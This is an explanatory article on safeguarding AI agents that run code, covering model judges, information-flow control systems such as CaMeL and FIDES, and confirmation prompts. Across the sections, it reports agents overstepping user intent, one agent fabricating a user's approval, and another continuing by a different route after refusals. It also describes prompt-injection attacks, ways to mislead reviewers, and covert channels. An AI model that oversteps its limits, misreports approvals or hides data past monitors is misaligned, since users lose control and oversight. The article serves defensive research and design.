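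Whenever Gemini uses its Linux shell or edits a file, a component called Policy Guardian inspects the command or edit, and any scripts it refers to, before they run. Fixed rules let routine operations through quickly. Ambiguous or riskier ones go to a model judge, which compares them with the user's original request and the session history. Policy Guardian blocks destructive commands and access to sensitive system paths. When a step is too broad or risky, it can return feedback so that Gemini tries a safer approach, or ask the user to confirm.

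The session history helps because whether a step is harmful can depend on what came before it. Packing a folder into a single file is ordinary, but it looks more suspicious if the previous step filled that folder with the user's invoices. Google is also concerned about agents that take unsafe shortcuts after a step fails, such as changing files outside the task's folder. A judge that could see the failed step would be more likely to recognise the shortcut.

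A separate component, the Action Safety Agent, checks what Gemini does on websites and in connected apps. Early on, it blocks abusive automation such as spam and bulk purchasing. Just before an action that changes something, it compares the user's request, the steps so far and the action's details, and asks for confirmation if the consequences are serious. Gemini also hands the browser over to the user at sign-in pages. In the newsletter task, Policy Guardian would probably review the script, and the Action Safety Agent would check the email to the colleague.

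Before launch, Google's security teams planted instructions in documents, emails and web pages to see whether Gemini would leak data, skip confirmations or misuse its sandbox. They turned their findings into automated tests that run continuously. The design is sensible, but Google doesn't disclose how many harmful scripts Policy Guardian misses, how many harmless ones it stops or how long the judge takes, so outsiders can't tell how well it works.

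### How often reviewers are wrong

AgentTrust and Caper do come with measurements. Yang, an independent researcher who wrote *AgentTrust* alone, built both of its test sets, which contain 300 and 630 proposed actions such as shell commands and file operations. For Caper, Wu and colleagues built 102 tasks in which the user asks the agent to run a tool that also destroys a protected file. Each task has a harmless version with the same request and command but a safe tool.

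| Reviewer | Test set | Harmful actions caught | Harmless actions flagged | Median delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentTrust, rules only | 300 actions | 94.6% | 2.3% | 1.7 ms |
| AgentTrust, rules and model judge | 300 actions | 99.2% | 9.0% | 1.5 s |
| AgentTrust, rules only | 630 actions | 93.6% | 2.1% | 2.0 ms |
| AgentTrust, rules and model judge | 630 actions | 99.7% | 4.8% | 8.6 ms |
| Caper | 102 tasks and their twins | 84.3% | 1.0% | 3.2 s |

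The 8.6 milliseconds is low because the rules alone were enough to decide more than half of the actions in that set. Actions sent to the model judge took about 1.6 seconds. Caper's delay was measured on a different test set, described below.

AgentTrust's detection rates probably overstate how well it would do on code it hasn't seen before. Yang used the smaller set to help develop the rules, and when the larger set exposed missing rules, he added them and then scored the system on the same set. The comparison between the rows is more reliable. With the model judge added, AgentTrust missed far fewer harmful actions but flagged many more harmless ones. AgentTrust also tracks sequences of actions across a session, but both sets present each action on its own, so the results don't show how much a session history like Policy Guardian's would help.

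The twins make Caper's test unusually demanding, because a reviewer can't pass it just by blocking certain commands. When the same judge had the full conversation but no report of what the command had done, it blocked 61.8% of the 102 twins. With the report, it blocked one. Wu and colleagues also ran Caper on SABER, a set of 682 tasks that another team built. Harm occurred in 6.7% of tasks with Caper and 19.7% without review. They first revised SABER's scoring to remove false positives, but Caper also did best under the original scoring.

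Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a two-stage model judge. A fast filter makes a yes-or-no decision on each action, and the model reasons at length only about the actions the filter flags. The second stage reduced false alarms from 8.5% to 0.4% of 10,000 tool calls by Anthropic's employees, but it also let more dangerous actions through. The complete system missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%.

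In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the judge identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to the action. For example, it treated a request to clean up a proposed code change as permission to overwrite the project's history. A request to tidy a mailbox is just as vague and could be misread in the same way.

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested the same system on deliberately ambiguous requests and found much worse results. According to BestHub's summary of the study, *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, the system let through 115 of the 142 actions it should have stopped, or 81%. Some of those actions were never reviewed, because Claude Code allows edits inside the project folder without sending them to the judge. Among the kinds of action the judge does review, the miss rate was still 70%.

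Anthropic has since improved the judge. In its August 2026 tests, the judge blocked 89% of the clearly dangerous commands it was shown. Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems for safety, attacked the judge with synthetic examples, and its miss rate on them fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic made changes.

These results differ so much mainly because the test sets do. *Cumulative and Audited Guardrail Tool Evolution for LLM Agent Safety* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports the same for ShieldAgent, an existing reviewer, which had an F1 score of 0.83 on one public test set and 0.18 on another. F1 combines misses and false alarms, and the best score is 1. An engineer choosing a reviewer for a mail agent should therefore test it on mail scripts.

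### Ten harmful scripts in 10,000

Error rates can also mislead because harmful scripts are rare. Suppose an agent writes 10,000 scripts, of which 10 are harmful, and a reviewer misses 10% of the harmful ones and flags 2% of the harmless ones. The reviewer misses one harmful script and flags the other nine, along with about 200 harmless ones. Someone who checked every flagged script would find that only about one in 23 was harmful.

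The same reviewer would seem far more reliable on a typical test set. In Yang's larger set, 344 of the 630 actions are dangerous. The reviewer would correctly flag about 310 of them and raise around six false alarms, so 98% of its alarms would be correct. This share is higher only because dangerous actions make up more than half of this set, compared with a thousandth of the 10,000 scripts.

When harmful scripts are this rare, the false alarm rate largely determines whether people can use a reviewer. With AgentTrust's error rates on the smaller set, adding the model judge would raise the number of false alarms among the 10,000 scripts from about 230 to 900. It would also catch, on average, 0.5 more of the ten harmful scripts. The extra false alarms might be worthwhile if one harmful script could send out a company's invoices, but not if the worst outcome is a few wrongly archived newsletters.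 Anthropic's judge, with its 0.4% false alarm rate, would raise about 40 false alarms and catch eight of the ten harmful scripts.

False alarms are less disruptive if they go back to the agent instead of a person. In Claude Code, the agent receives the reason for a refusal and usually finds another way to do the task. The system involves the user only after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session.

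The calculation also assumes that the reviewer misses harmful scripts at a fixed rate. This is reasonable for code that is harmful by accident, but an attacker who can test scripts against the same reviewer would choose one that gets through, and the miss rate for that script would be close to 100%.

### When the judge reads the planted text

A model judge can fail for the same reason as the agent it reviews. Suppose a newsletter contains a false claim that the user has already arranged for copies of all invoices to go to an outside accounts address. The agent acts on this claim and writes a script that sends the copies. If the judge also reads the newsletter, it may approve the script because of the same claim. The risk is probably greatest when the judge and the agent are the same model, because text that misleads one is likely to mislead the other.

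Anthropic reduces this risk by limiting what the judge can read. The judge receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the emails, files or web pages that the tools return. If a script sent invoices to an address that the user never mentioned, the judge would receive the script but not the text that made sending them seem justified. Anthropic also removes the agent's explanations, because a misled agent might argue persuasively for what it is doing.

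If the user asks the agent to email "Bob" and the agent finds the address in the mailbox, a judge that can't see the agent's messages or the tool results can't tell whether the agent found the address or made it up. Even so, Anthropic found that the judge did worse on a test of overstepping agents when it received them. The judge missed the fewest overstepping actions when it didn't see the user's messages either, but it then blocked actions that users had plainly asked for.

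Caper's judge reads excerpts of tool outputs and is instructed to treat them as evidence, not commands. The judge may not follow that instruction, and Wu and colleagues did not test Caper against an attacker who had adapted to it. In its account, Google doesn't specify whether the session history given to Policy Guardian's judge includes the contents of emails. If it does, the judge's reliability depends partly on the classifiers that scan those emails beforehand.

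Anthropic commissioned an independent test by Trajectory Labs that included 72 scenarios with planted instructions, each run ten times. None of the attacks succeeded against three recent Claude models with the judge switched on. However, only 0.09% succeeded on average without any such safeguards, so the test gives little evidence about the judge itself.

A model judge that never sees the mailbox can still receive planted text if the agent copies it into the script, for instance in a comment. The harness can remove comments before the review, but not text that the program needs, such as the body of an email. Pattern rules and static analysers don't interpret such text as instructions, so a planted claim that the user has approved something doesn't affect them. A harness should therefore let a model judge add to their refusals but never overturn them.

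## Controlling where data may flow

A program can leak data using only calls that a broker would allow and a reviewer would consider normal. Suppose the user wants the summary to describe the newsletters' contents, so the engineer lets the program read whole messages of any age. Planted text then makes the program copy the link from a recent password-reset message into the summary. The rules let the program read mail and email the colleague because the task requires both, so it can send the colleague the link.

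To prevent this, the software has to follow the data from one call to the next. Information-flow control labels data when a program reads it, updates the labels as the program combines data, and checks them before any data leaves. Dorothy Denning published a mathematical model of such labels in 1976.

### Labelling the mailbox

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) gives each piece of data two labels. One records whether an outsider could have influenced the data, and the other lists who may read it. When a program combines two pieces of data, the result is untrusted if either piece is, and only people who may read both pieces may read the result. For example, if Ann, Bob and Carol may read one file and Bob, Carol and Dan may read another, only Bob and Carol may read a text that draws on both.

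For the newsletter task, the labels could look like this:

| Data | Trusted? | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|
| The user's request, with the colleague's address | Yes | Anyone |
| A newsletter | No | Anyone |
| An invoice | No | The user |
| A password-reset message | No | The user |
| A summary of newsletters only | No | Anyone |
| A summary that also draws on the reset message | No | The user |

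Before each call, the software checks that any action with real consequences comes from trusted data and that information goes only to people allowed to read it. For the email to the colleague, an engineer would require a trusted address but accept an untrusted body, since any summary of newsletters draws on text by strangers. The honest summary passes. The summary with the reset link fails because the colleague isn't allowed to read it, and an email to an address the program found in a newsletter fails because the address is untrusted.

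Someone has to choose rules for labeling the mail, and the obvious ones can be wrong. Costa and colleagues suggest inferring an email's permitted readers from its sender and recipients. Under that rule, the colleague couldn't receive even an honest summary, because the newsletters were addressed only to the user. The engineer might instead label mail from known newsletter senders public and all other mail private. But if the user's bank sent newsletters and reset links from the same address, the reset links would also be labeled public.

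### When the data chooses the branch

A message can also affect what a program does without any of the message's text appearing in a call. If the program archives every message that contains the phrase "weekly digest", anyone who puts that phrase in an email triggers a call to the archive function. Information-flow control deals with this by labelling the program's position in the code as well as its data. While a branch runs, everything the program does in it takes on the labels of the branch's condition.

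In the newsletter task, this makes every archiving call untrusted, because the program chooses messages based on text that strangers wrote. If archiving required a trusted decision, the task would be impossible. The engineer can keep the rule for sending but relax it for archiving, because the broker limits archiving to 2,000 old messages and the user can reverse it.

Secrets can also leak through a branch. Suppose the summary normally ends with "Best wishes", but the program changes this to "Kind regards" if the mailbox contains a message from a clinic. A simple tracker marks the ending as private if the branch runs, but leaves it public if the branch is skipped. A colleague who knew how the program worked would then learn from "Best wishes" that the clinic hadn't written. Preventing this leak requires working out what the skipped branch would have changed, which can't be done just by monitoring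 the program as it runs.

### CaMeL's plan and its two models

CaMeL, introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov et al., 2025), combines labels with a rule about which model may read what. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) describes it as a refinement of the dual-LLM pattern, which Willison proposed in 2023. In this pattern, a privileged model plans the task and calls the tools but never reads untrusted data. A quarantined model reads the untrusted data and answers questions about it, but has no tools.

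In CaMeL, the privileged model writes its plan as a program in a language that resembles Python. A simplified plan for the newsletters might look like this, where `ask` sends a question to the quarantined model:

```
old  = mail.search(older_than = "6 months")
news = [m for m in old if ask("Is this a newsletter?", m, yes_or_no)]
mail.archive(news)
text = ask("Summarise these newsletters", news, string)
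mail.send(to = colleague, body = text)
```

The privileged model writes all five lines from the user's request, before any software opens the mailbox. CaMeL's interpreter then runs the plan. It records where each value came from and who may read it, and before each tool call, it checks these records against that tool's policy. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) calls the records capabilities, but they are labels on data, unlike Hardy's capabilities, which grant access to a file.

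An instruction in a newsletter can't make this plan send the invoices to a stranger. The plan contains only one email, to the colleague, and the model that wrote it never received the newsletter. The instruction can still influence the quarantined model's answers. In the second line, each question covers one message, so a planted instruction can change the answer only for the message that contains it. The summary draws on all the newsletters at once, so a single instruction could falsify all of it.

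The quarantined model can also leak data. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) gives the example of an agent that answers an email and has access to the user's private notes. Text planted in the email gets the quarantined model to quote the notes in its reply, which the plan then sends. Separating the two models doesn't prevent this, but labels do, because any answer the model produces with access to the notes is labeled private. This applies even if the answer doesn't use the notes, so a good plan gives the quarantined model only what it needs for each question.

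Garby and colleagues found two gaps in CaMeL's tracking. Its interpreter updates a variable's label only on the branch it takes, which is the weakness in the "Best wishes" example. CaMeL can also leak a secret when it retries a failed plan, because the retry loop is ordinary Python outside the tracked interpreter, and whether the policy blocks an attempt can depend on the secret. One blocked attempt reveals very little, but unlimited retries could reveal the whole secret.

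Both gaps matter mainly if the code is hostile, because a plan would have to be written to exploit them. Planted text has little chance to shape the plan, because it could reach the privileged model only through error messages from failed attempts, and CaMeL censors those messages.

### FIDES

Costa and colleagues at Microsoft designed FIDES for agents that choose one tool call at a time. When a tool returns data that is less trusted than the conversation so far, FIDES stores it in a variable and shows the planning model only the variable's name. The model can pass the variable on without reading its contents, for example to forward three emails as a chat message. It can also have a quarantined model summarise the emails and store the result in another variable.

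Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) point out in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* that a plan in CaMeL can't depend on what the tools return, whereas the planning model in FIDES can open a variable and change its plan. Opening the variable makes the whole conversation untrusted, and FIDES then blocks any action that requires trust.

Sometimes the planning model needs to learn only one fact. In an example by Costa and colleagues, the user asks the agent to check three emails for a meeting request and create a calendar event if there is one. The quarantined model answers yes or no, and the planning model reads only that answer. The answer is still untrusted, but a single bit is too small to hold a planted instruction, so a policy can allow it to influence the calendar. The bits add up over many questions. One yes-or-no answer for each of 1,800 newsletters comes to 225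 bytes, enough for a couple of sentences, so a policy should limit the total as well as the size of each answer.

FIDES suits short tasks better than the newsletter task because its planning model needs a turn for every call, while a CaMeL plan can loop through the mailbox. Costa and colleagues prove that FIDES provides explicit secrecy, meaning that private data can't pass directly into public data, but an outsider may still learn something from which calls the agent makes. They chose not to prevent this because they would have had to block nearly every public action after the agent had read anything private.

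### The price of the checks

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with GPT-4o on the AgentDojo benchmark, whose tasks Shi and colleagues also used to test Progent. The table shows the share of tasks each agent completed when nobody was attacking it, and how many attacks succeeded in a separate test. The count leaves out cases that the benchmark wrongly scored as successful attacks.

| Agent | Office | Travel | Banking | Chat | Successful attacks |
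|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% | 152 |
| Ordinary agent with label checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% | 0 |
| FIDES, checks off | 63.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 63.8% | 21 |
| FIDES, checks on | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% | 0 |

The checks stopped every attack but greatly reduced the number of tasks completed. Averaged over the four groups, the ordinary agent without checks completed 84% of the tasks, and FIDES with checks completed 50%. The paper's claim that FIDES completes 8% more tasks than a basic agent is true only when both have the checks on. The drop is smaller with more capable models. With o1, an early reasoning model, FIDES came within 6.3% of the ordinary agent when neither had checks.

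Garby and colleagues found a similar drop in task completion when they ran CaMeL on AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks, three times each. With its policy checks off, CaMeL completed 67% of the tasks using GPT-5.2 and 71% using MiMo-v2.5. With the checks on, it completed 37.5% using either model. With so few tasks, each figure has a margin of error of more than 20 percentage points, but the drop was large with both models.

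In return, the checks stopped very few additional attacks. Of the attack runs that finished, 5 of 622 succeeded with the checks off and none of 588 with them on. Most of the protection in this test came from writing the plan before reading any data. In 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack, the attacker needed a step that would never appear in a plan for the user's task. The labels matter in the other 47, where the plan already includes the kind of call the attacker wants. The reset link in the summary is this kind of case, because any plan for the newsletter task has to email the colleague.

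### Fewer approvals and better proofs

Kolluri and colleagues argue that such comparisons are unfair to information-flow control because they let the unprotected agent act freely, whereas a careful company would have a person approve each consequential action. They consider it fairer to count the tasks an agent can finish without any approvals. With the model o3-mini, an ordinary agent finished only 24% of AgentDojo's tasks this way, because every consequential call needed approval. FIDES, which needed approval only for calls that failed a check, finished 50%. The researchers' own agent, Prudentia, finished 59%.

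Prudentia extends FIDES by telling the planning model about the labels and policies, so it can avoid opening untrusted data unnecessarily. It can also ask the user to endorse data, which relabels the data as trusted. If an email lists ten tasks that each need a consequential call, the user can endorse the email once instead of approving ten calls. But if an attacker has added an eleventh task and the user overlooks it, the agent will carry that out too.

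When a task doesn't depend on strangers' text, the checks can block attacks without making the agent less useful. On WASP, a test with simulated websites, Prudentia blocked all the attacks, needed no approvals and completed at least as many tasks as an ordinary agent. The tasks were only to post a comment or upvote a post.

Garby and colleagues built Randori, an agent that writes its plans in a small language that tracks labels at every step, including through branches. Randori tests its program on invented data until it works, and only then runs it on the real account. Error messages from real data therefore can't influence the plan, and retrying after a failure can't repeat a payment. The plan can endorse particular data as trusted, but the model has to write those endorsements before it sees anything untrusted.

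With its checks on, Randori completed 75% of the banking tasks using GPT-5.2 and 65% using MiMo-v2.5, about the same as CaMeL with its checks off. Without endorsement, the completion rate for MiMo-v2.5 fell to 54%. Only 2 of 1,296 attack runs across three models succeeded. These results are promising but cover only one of AgentDojo's four groups of tasks.

Developers can already try this approach in Microsoft's Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents, which added FIDES as an experimental feature in May 2026 (Microsoft, 2026). However, *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) concludes that the overhead of existing methods makes them hard to use where an agent has to respond quickly. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Agent Traces to Trust*, list FIDES among the systems without peer review, so the evidence for it needs some caution, although CaMeL has passed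 peer review.

### "Do what this email asks"

Information-flow control works best when the user's request determines the agent's steps. Costa and colleagues call a task data-dependent if no single sequence of calls would work for all the data the agent might find. They classify 5% of AgentDojo's office tasks and 44% of its banking tasks as data-dependent.

"Do what this email asks" is the extreme case, because the steps are in the email. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* notes that a planning model that isn't allowed to read untrusted text can't plan such a task. FIDES could open the email, but would then refuse any consequential action the email requested. Randori could endorse the email, but whoever wrote it would then control the agent.

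Both successful attacks on Randori worked this way. The user asked the agent to read a file and make the payment described in it, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. Without endorsement, the agent would have blocked the attack, but it also couldn't have made a legitimate payment. Tiffany and colleagues' Sapien carries the same risk with sources that the user names.

A planning model can also give up its protection by accident. In two runs of CaMeL with the checks off, the user asked the agent to follow a file's instructions precisely. The planning model wrote a program that would carry out whichever tool call the file specified. Although the planning model never read the file, whoever wrote the file could still choose what the agent did.

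Garby and colleagues found that four independent systems, including CaMeL and FIDES, have trouble with mostly the same few cases, which they regard as the limit of the method. A label can record who wrote an email, but not whether the user would agree to the request in it. When a task depends on that judgment, someone has to review the steps before the agent carries them out.

### What a monitor can enforce

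The difficulty with skipped branches is an instance of a more general limit. Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), studied mechanisms that watch a program run and stop it just before it breaks a rule, as a broker does. He showed that such a mechanism can enforce a rule only if the rule meets three conditions:

- The rule judges each run on its own, without reference to other runs.
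- Once a run has broken the rule, nothing the program does later can make the run acceptable.
- Any run that breaks the rule does so after a finite number of steps.

Rules that meet all three are called safety properties, and they state that some bad thing never happens. "Never send more than one email" is an example.

Noninterference, the rule that no secret may influence the output, fails the first condition. It requires that an outsider see the same output from any two mailboxes that differ only in their secrets. Suppose a monitor watches the program send a summary that ends with "Best wishes". The phrase reveals nothing if the program always ends its emails that way. But if the program would have written "Kind regards" after finding a message from the clinic, the recipient could infer that there was none. The monitor can't distinguish these cases because it sees only one run.

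A monitor can still prevent such leaks by enforcing a stricter rule. Schneider's example is a rule against sending anything after reading a file. To enforce it, the monitor only has to remember whether the program has read a file. A program that obeys the rule can't send out what it read, but the rule also stops a harmless program that reads a newsletter and then sends "All done". Labels are a more precise version of the same idea, but they can also block harmless output, such as the result of counting the characters in a reset message and multiplying by zero.

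Garby and colleagues proved noninterference for Randori's language by reasoning about the language's rules, so their proof covers every possible run. Any program that follows the rules satisfies noninterference, unless it endorses data. Endorsing untrusted data gives up some protection against planted text, but a second theorem shows that it can't expose secrets.

Because a model's answers are partly random, the proof compares probabilities. If two mailboxes differ only in their secrets, the probabilities of the visible results must fit one common distribution, except for differences caused by runs that fail to finish. The proof was checked with Lean, and the interpreter in it is the same program that runs the agent. The guarantee does not cover what an outsider learns from whether a run finishes, and it depends on the engineer labelling the data correctly.

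*Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, by Basin, Jugé and colleagues, refines Schneider's result by distinguishing events that a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe. For example, a broker can refuse to send an email, but it can't stop a reset message from arriving while the program runs. It can only withhold the message from the program.

### When only the sandbox has a label

CaMeL and Randori can label individual values because their own interpreters execute every line of the plan. This also helps against hostile code. Garby and colleagues show that even if an attacker completely controls the planning model, the program it writes must obey the policy, as long as the program can't endorse data. However, the agent must write in a language the interpreter supports. Models know Python much better than Randori's new language, and the researchers consider this one reason Randori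 failed some tasks.

Most agents write ordinary Python and run it in a sandbox. The broker can monitor what the program requests and tries to send, but not what happens to the data in between. Hostile code could disguise a reset link as part of a harmless-looking sentence. The broker therefore has to treat anything leaving the sandbox as if it may contain anything that entered it, and keep one label for the whole sandbox. Each message the program reads can reduce, but never increase, the number of people who may receive its output.

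This rule lets a program email the colleague if it has read only public newsletters, but blocks the email if the program has also read an invoice, even if the summary doesn't mention the invoice. The rule would usually block the newsletter program, because the program has to look through private mail to find the newsletters.

The engineer can solve this by dividing the task between two sandboxes. The program in the first examines all the old mail and archives the newsletters, but can't send anything. The program in the second receives messages only from a fixed list of newsletter senders and writes the summary. The broker should choose these messages itself and hide from the second program which ones the first has archived, since hostile code in the first sandbox could use either choice to pass on information. If the summary has to include the number of archived messages, the broker can add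 it. A number from 0 to 2,000 can carry at most 11 bits, which is less information than a four-digit PIN contains.

If the code is mistaken, both approaches stop it from sending private data to the colleague, though the sandbox label blocks more legitimate work than CaMeL does. They differ more when planted text steers the code. CaMeL stops that text from adding a step to the plan, but in a labelled sandbox the text may rewrite the entire program, and the label prevents only the leak. The program could still archive the wrong messages or send the colleague a false summary. Hostile code faces the same limits, provided it can't escape the sandbox or exploit a flaw in the interpreter.

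### The confinement problem

Some leaks remain even if every label is correct. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) asked how a customer could use someone else's program on private data without it passing the data to the program's owner. He observed that a program that does its job badly leaves wrong results as evidence, but a leak usually leaves no sign.

The simplest leaks use storage, such as a file that the program's owner can read later. A program can also hide data in a legitimate message. Lampson's example was the bill for using the program, since the amount could encode some of the customer's data. He used the term "covert channels" for effects not intended for communication. For example, a program could alternate between heavy and light use of the computer, and another program on the same machine could detect the pattern from changes in speed.

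In the newsletter task, the summary is a legitimate message like the bill, and its arrival time is a covert channel. If the program can choose any second of the day to send the email, the arrival time can carry about 16 bits. Labels don't detect this because the information isn't in any value the program sends. Costa and colleagues explicitly exclude timing and network packet size from FIDES's guarantee.

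Lampson considered total isolation, in which the program may not call any other program, but thought it impractical. He proposed instead that the customer determine everything an outsider can observe. A broker could apply this to the newsletter task by sending the summary at exactly six o'clock, regardless of when the program finished it. Lampson also required that a confined program keep no memory between calls, which an engineer can ensure by deleting the sandbox after each task.

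If full protection is impractical, the customer can limit how much information a channel carries. The limit needed depends on the secret. At 16 bits a night, a hostile program would need two nights to reveal a fixed six-digit code. A reset link with 128 random bits would take eight nights and would almost certainly expire first.

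## Confirming, logging and undoing actions

Labels can keep a reset link out of the colleague's email, but they don't show whether the user wants to send the email at all. An engineer can have the broker ask the user for confirmation before the most important actions. Afterwards, the user can check a log to see what the program did and undo as much of it as possible.

### Which actions need a confirmation

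Some vendors' assistants ask for approval before nearly every action. According to Mistral AI's *Safety and approvals*, the company's Work assistant stops before any action that creates, modifies, sends, posts or deletes something in an outside service. The user can approve that one action or allow the function for the rest of the session. In the newsletter task, a strict version of this rule would require the user to approve the archiving of each message. A user who got tired of the prompts and allowed archiving for the session would not be asked about the remaining messages.

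Under a more selective rule, the guardrail asks the user to confirm an action only when it is irreversible, reaches someone besides the user, or changes many items at once. The email to the colleague needs confirmation because nobody can take it back. Archiving 1,800 newsletters also needs it, though archiving one doesn't, because a mistake in a large selection would be tedious to find and repair. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, also suggests stronger warnings or an additional confirmation when consequences are hard to reverse.

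One practitioner in that study refused several requests, then found that the agent had carried on by another route. A broker should therefore treat a refusal as a rule for the rest of the task. If the user refuses an email to one address, the broker should reject every later request to email that address, whichever program makes it.

### What the prompt should contain

Suppose the prompt reads "The agent wants to email the summary to your colleague. Allow?" This is only the agent's description, and a steered agent could describe an email to a stranger in the same words. The broker has the draft itself, so it should build the prompt from that:

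```
Send 1 email
To:        bob@example.com     Cc: none     Bcc: none
Subject:   Newsletter clean-up
Text:      (all 640 characters, in full)
Attached:  nothing
```

The prompt gives the full address because a display name can be misleading. When the user approves, the broker stores a fingerprint of the email, a short code computed from its recipients and contents. It recomputes the fingerprint just before sending and asks again if anything has changed. The user's answer must also reach the broker directly, because if it passed through the agent's conversation, the agent could make it up, as happened in one run of Wang and colleagues' inbox experiment.

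A confirmation prompt can describe an action exactly and still omit the reason it is wrong. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Planted text gets the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file, which the agent then asks to send. The recipient is approved and the file name looks ordinary, so the user can spot the problem only by knowing how the agent made the file.

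Their solution is a monitor that records each tool call and tracks which sources went into each file, much as labels do. The prompt draws on this record to show the user's original instruction, the exact action and a sentence about its consequence, for example that the attachment contains raw invoice rows. The researchers tested this prompt and three simpler ones on 80 volunteers, who each made twelve decisions.

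| What the prompt contained | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The exact action, the user's instruction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

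Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. The benefit of organising those facts is less certain, because with only 20 people per prompt, the true effect could range from 20 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals to 4 points more. When the violation depended on a chain of several steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with each of the two fuller prompts.

The monitor was more effective when it blocked actions itself. With one of the two models tested, malicious runs that caused harm fell from 52 of 120 to 6, while completed legitimate tasks fell only from 104 to 100. Hossain and colleagues suggest leaving clear cases to the software and asking people only when the monitor lacks the evidence to decide. In the newsletter task, a broker with a fixed recipient should therefore refuse to email a stranger rather than ask for permission.

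### How often people catch a bad request

When Anthropic first described auto mode, it reported that Claude Code users approved 93% of permission prompts. In August 2026, it put the figure at 97%. Most commands are harmless and deserve approval, so these figures don't prove that users are careless. A more informative test is to plant a bad request and count how many people refuse it.

Anthropic tested approval prompts on 1,053 paid testers working on a coding task. One prompt in each session contained a clearly dangerous command, and only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, but about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. The decline is consistent with approval fatigue, the habit of clicking through prompts without reading them, but testers who got through 50 prompts may also have been the fastest clickers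 from the start. The testers weren't working on their own code, which may have made them less careful. Anthropic also used the study to argue for replacing prompts with its model judge, so an independent repeat would be valuable.

Fatigue can't be the whole reason people approve actions they didn't ask for. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. People who had to decide on every action still approved 40% of those seven, and 35% of these people let the assistant permanently delete an old work timesheet. The action approved most often, by 88%, was a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which many may have considered helpful. Without that call, the overall approval rate falls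 to 32%. Eighteen prompts are probably too few to tire anyone, so participants may have trusted the assistant's judgement or failed to compare the action with the original request.

Another group in Yan's study set rules in advance for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each, and chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. The rules reduced the average number of prompts from 18 to about 11, but the group approved 67% of the excessive actions it was asked about. Yan recruited some of these participants later than the others, so the comparison isn't fully randomised. Still, the result doesn't support the hope that people who see fewer prompts will automatically read them more carefully.

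*Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) found that people grant an agent fewer permissions after it makes mistakes. This caution is sensible protection against buggy code but little help against planted text, which can steer an agent that has made no mistakes for months.

People in these studies refused between 14% and 76% of bad requests, depending on the prompt and the set-up. Half of the requests in Hossain and colleagues' study were unsafe, which gave people reason to be suspicious, while Anthropic's testers saw only one unsafe request in a session. Bad requests are also rare in real use, so Anthropic's figure is probably closer to what an ordinary user would achieve, although most people find an email address easier to judge than a shell command.

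Poor confirmation prompts have contributed to real losses. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of those, the agent acted under automatic approval, which some users had switched on to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files. For example, a prompt to run a script doesn't show what the script will do.

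### 1,800 prompts or nine

Participants in Yan's study who decided on every action took about eight seconds per prompt. At that pace, approving 1,800 newsletters one by one would take about four hours. If each prompt gave the message's sender, subject and date, a user who paid attention to every one could catch every mistake, but few people would still be paying attention when the boarding pass came up as message 1,200.

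With batches of 200, the user answers nine prompts. Nobody will read 200 subject lines in each, so the broker should group the messages by sender:

```
Archive 200 messages (batch 4 of 9)
   84   news@weekly-recipes.example
   61   tickets@city-theatre.example
   38   service@nordbank.example
   17   from 6 other senders   [show]
Oldest: 11 January 2022        Newest: 8 March 2023
```

The user can check the count, the dates and the main senders, and would probably notice the bank. But the user would miss an important message from an address that mostly sends newsletters, because the prompt doesn't list individual messages. If each batch took 33 seconds, as decisions did with Hossain and colleagues' best prompt, all nine would take about five minutes.

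The user could also approve the complete list once, before any archiving begins. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) calls this plan-level approval. People seem to give plans more thought, since Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents but only 3% of individual requests. Some of the rejected plans probably just needed changes, so closer attention doesn't explain the whole difference. For the newsletters, one approval for the list and another for the email is probably best. Nine separate approvals are better only if the user wants to inspect the mailbox after the first batch.

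Engineers can also remove prompts that another guardrail makes unnecessary. The same paper cites Anthropic's finding that letting commands run without approval inside a sandbox reduced Claude Code's prompts by 84%. This is safe only if the sandbox is configured correctly.

### What Google and Anthropic ask users to confirm

Google's Workspace MCP servers and command-line tool have made users confirm certain operations since November 2026. According to Help Net Security, these include sending email, changing who can access a Drive file and making bulk edits. Mynavi News describes the email rule more narrowly, as covering messages to people outside the company, and adds that administrators set the policy. Routine work such as drafting doesn't require confirmation.

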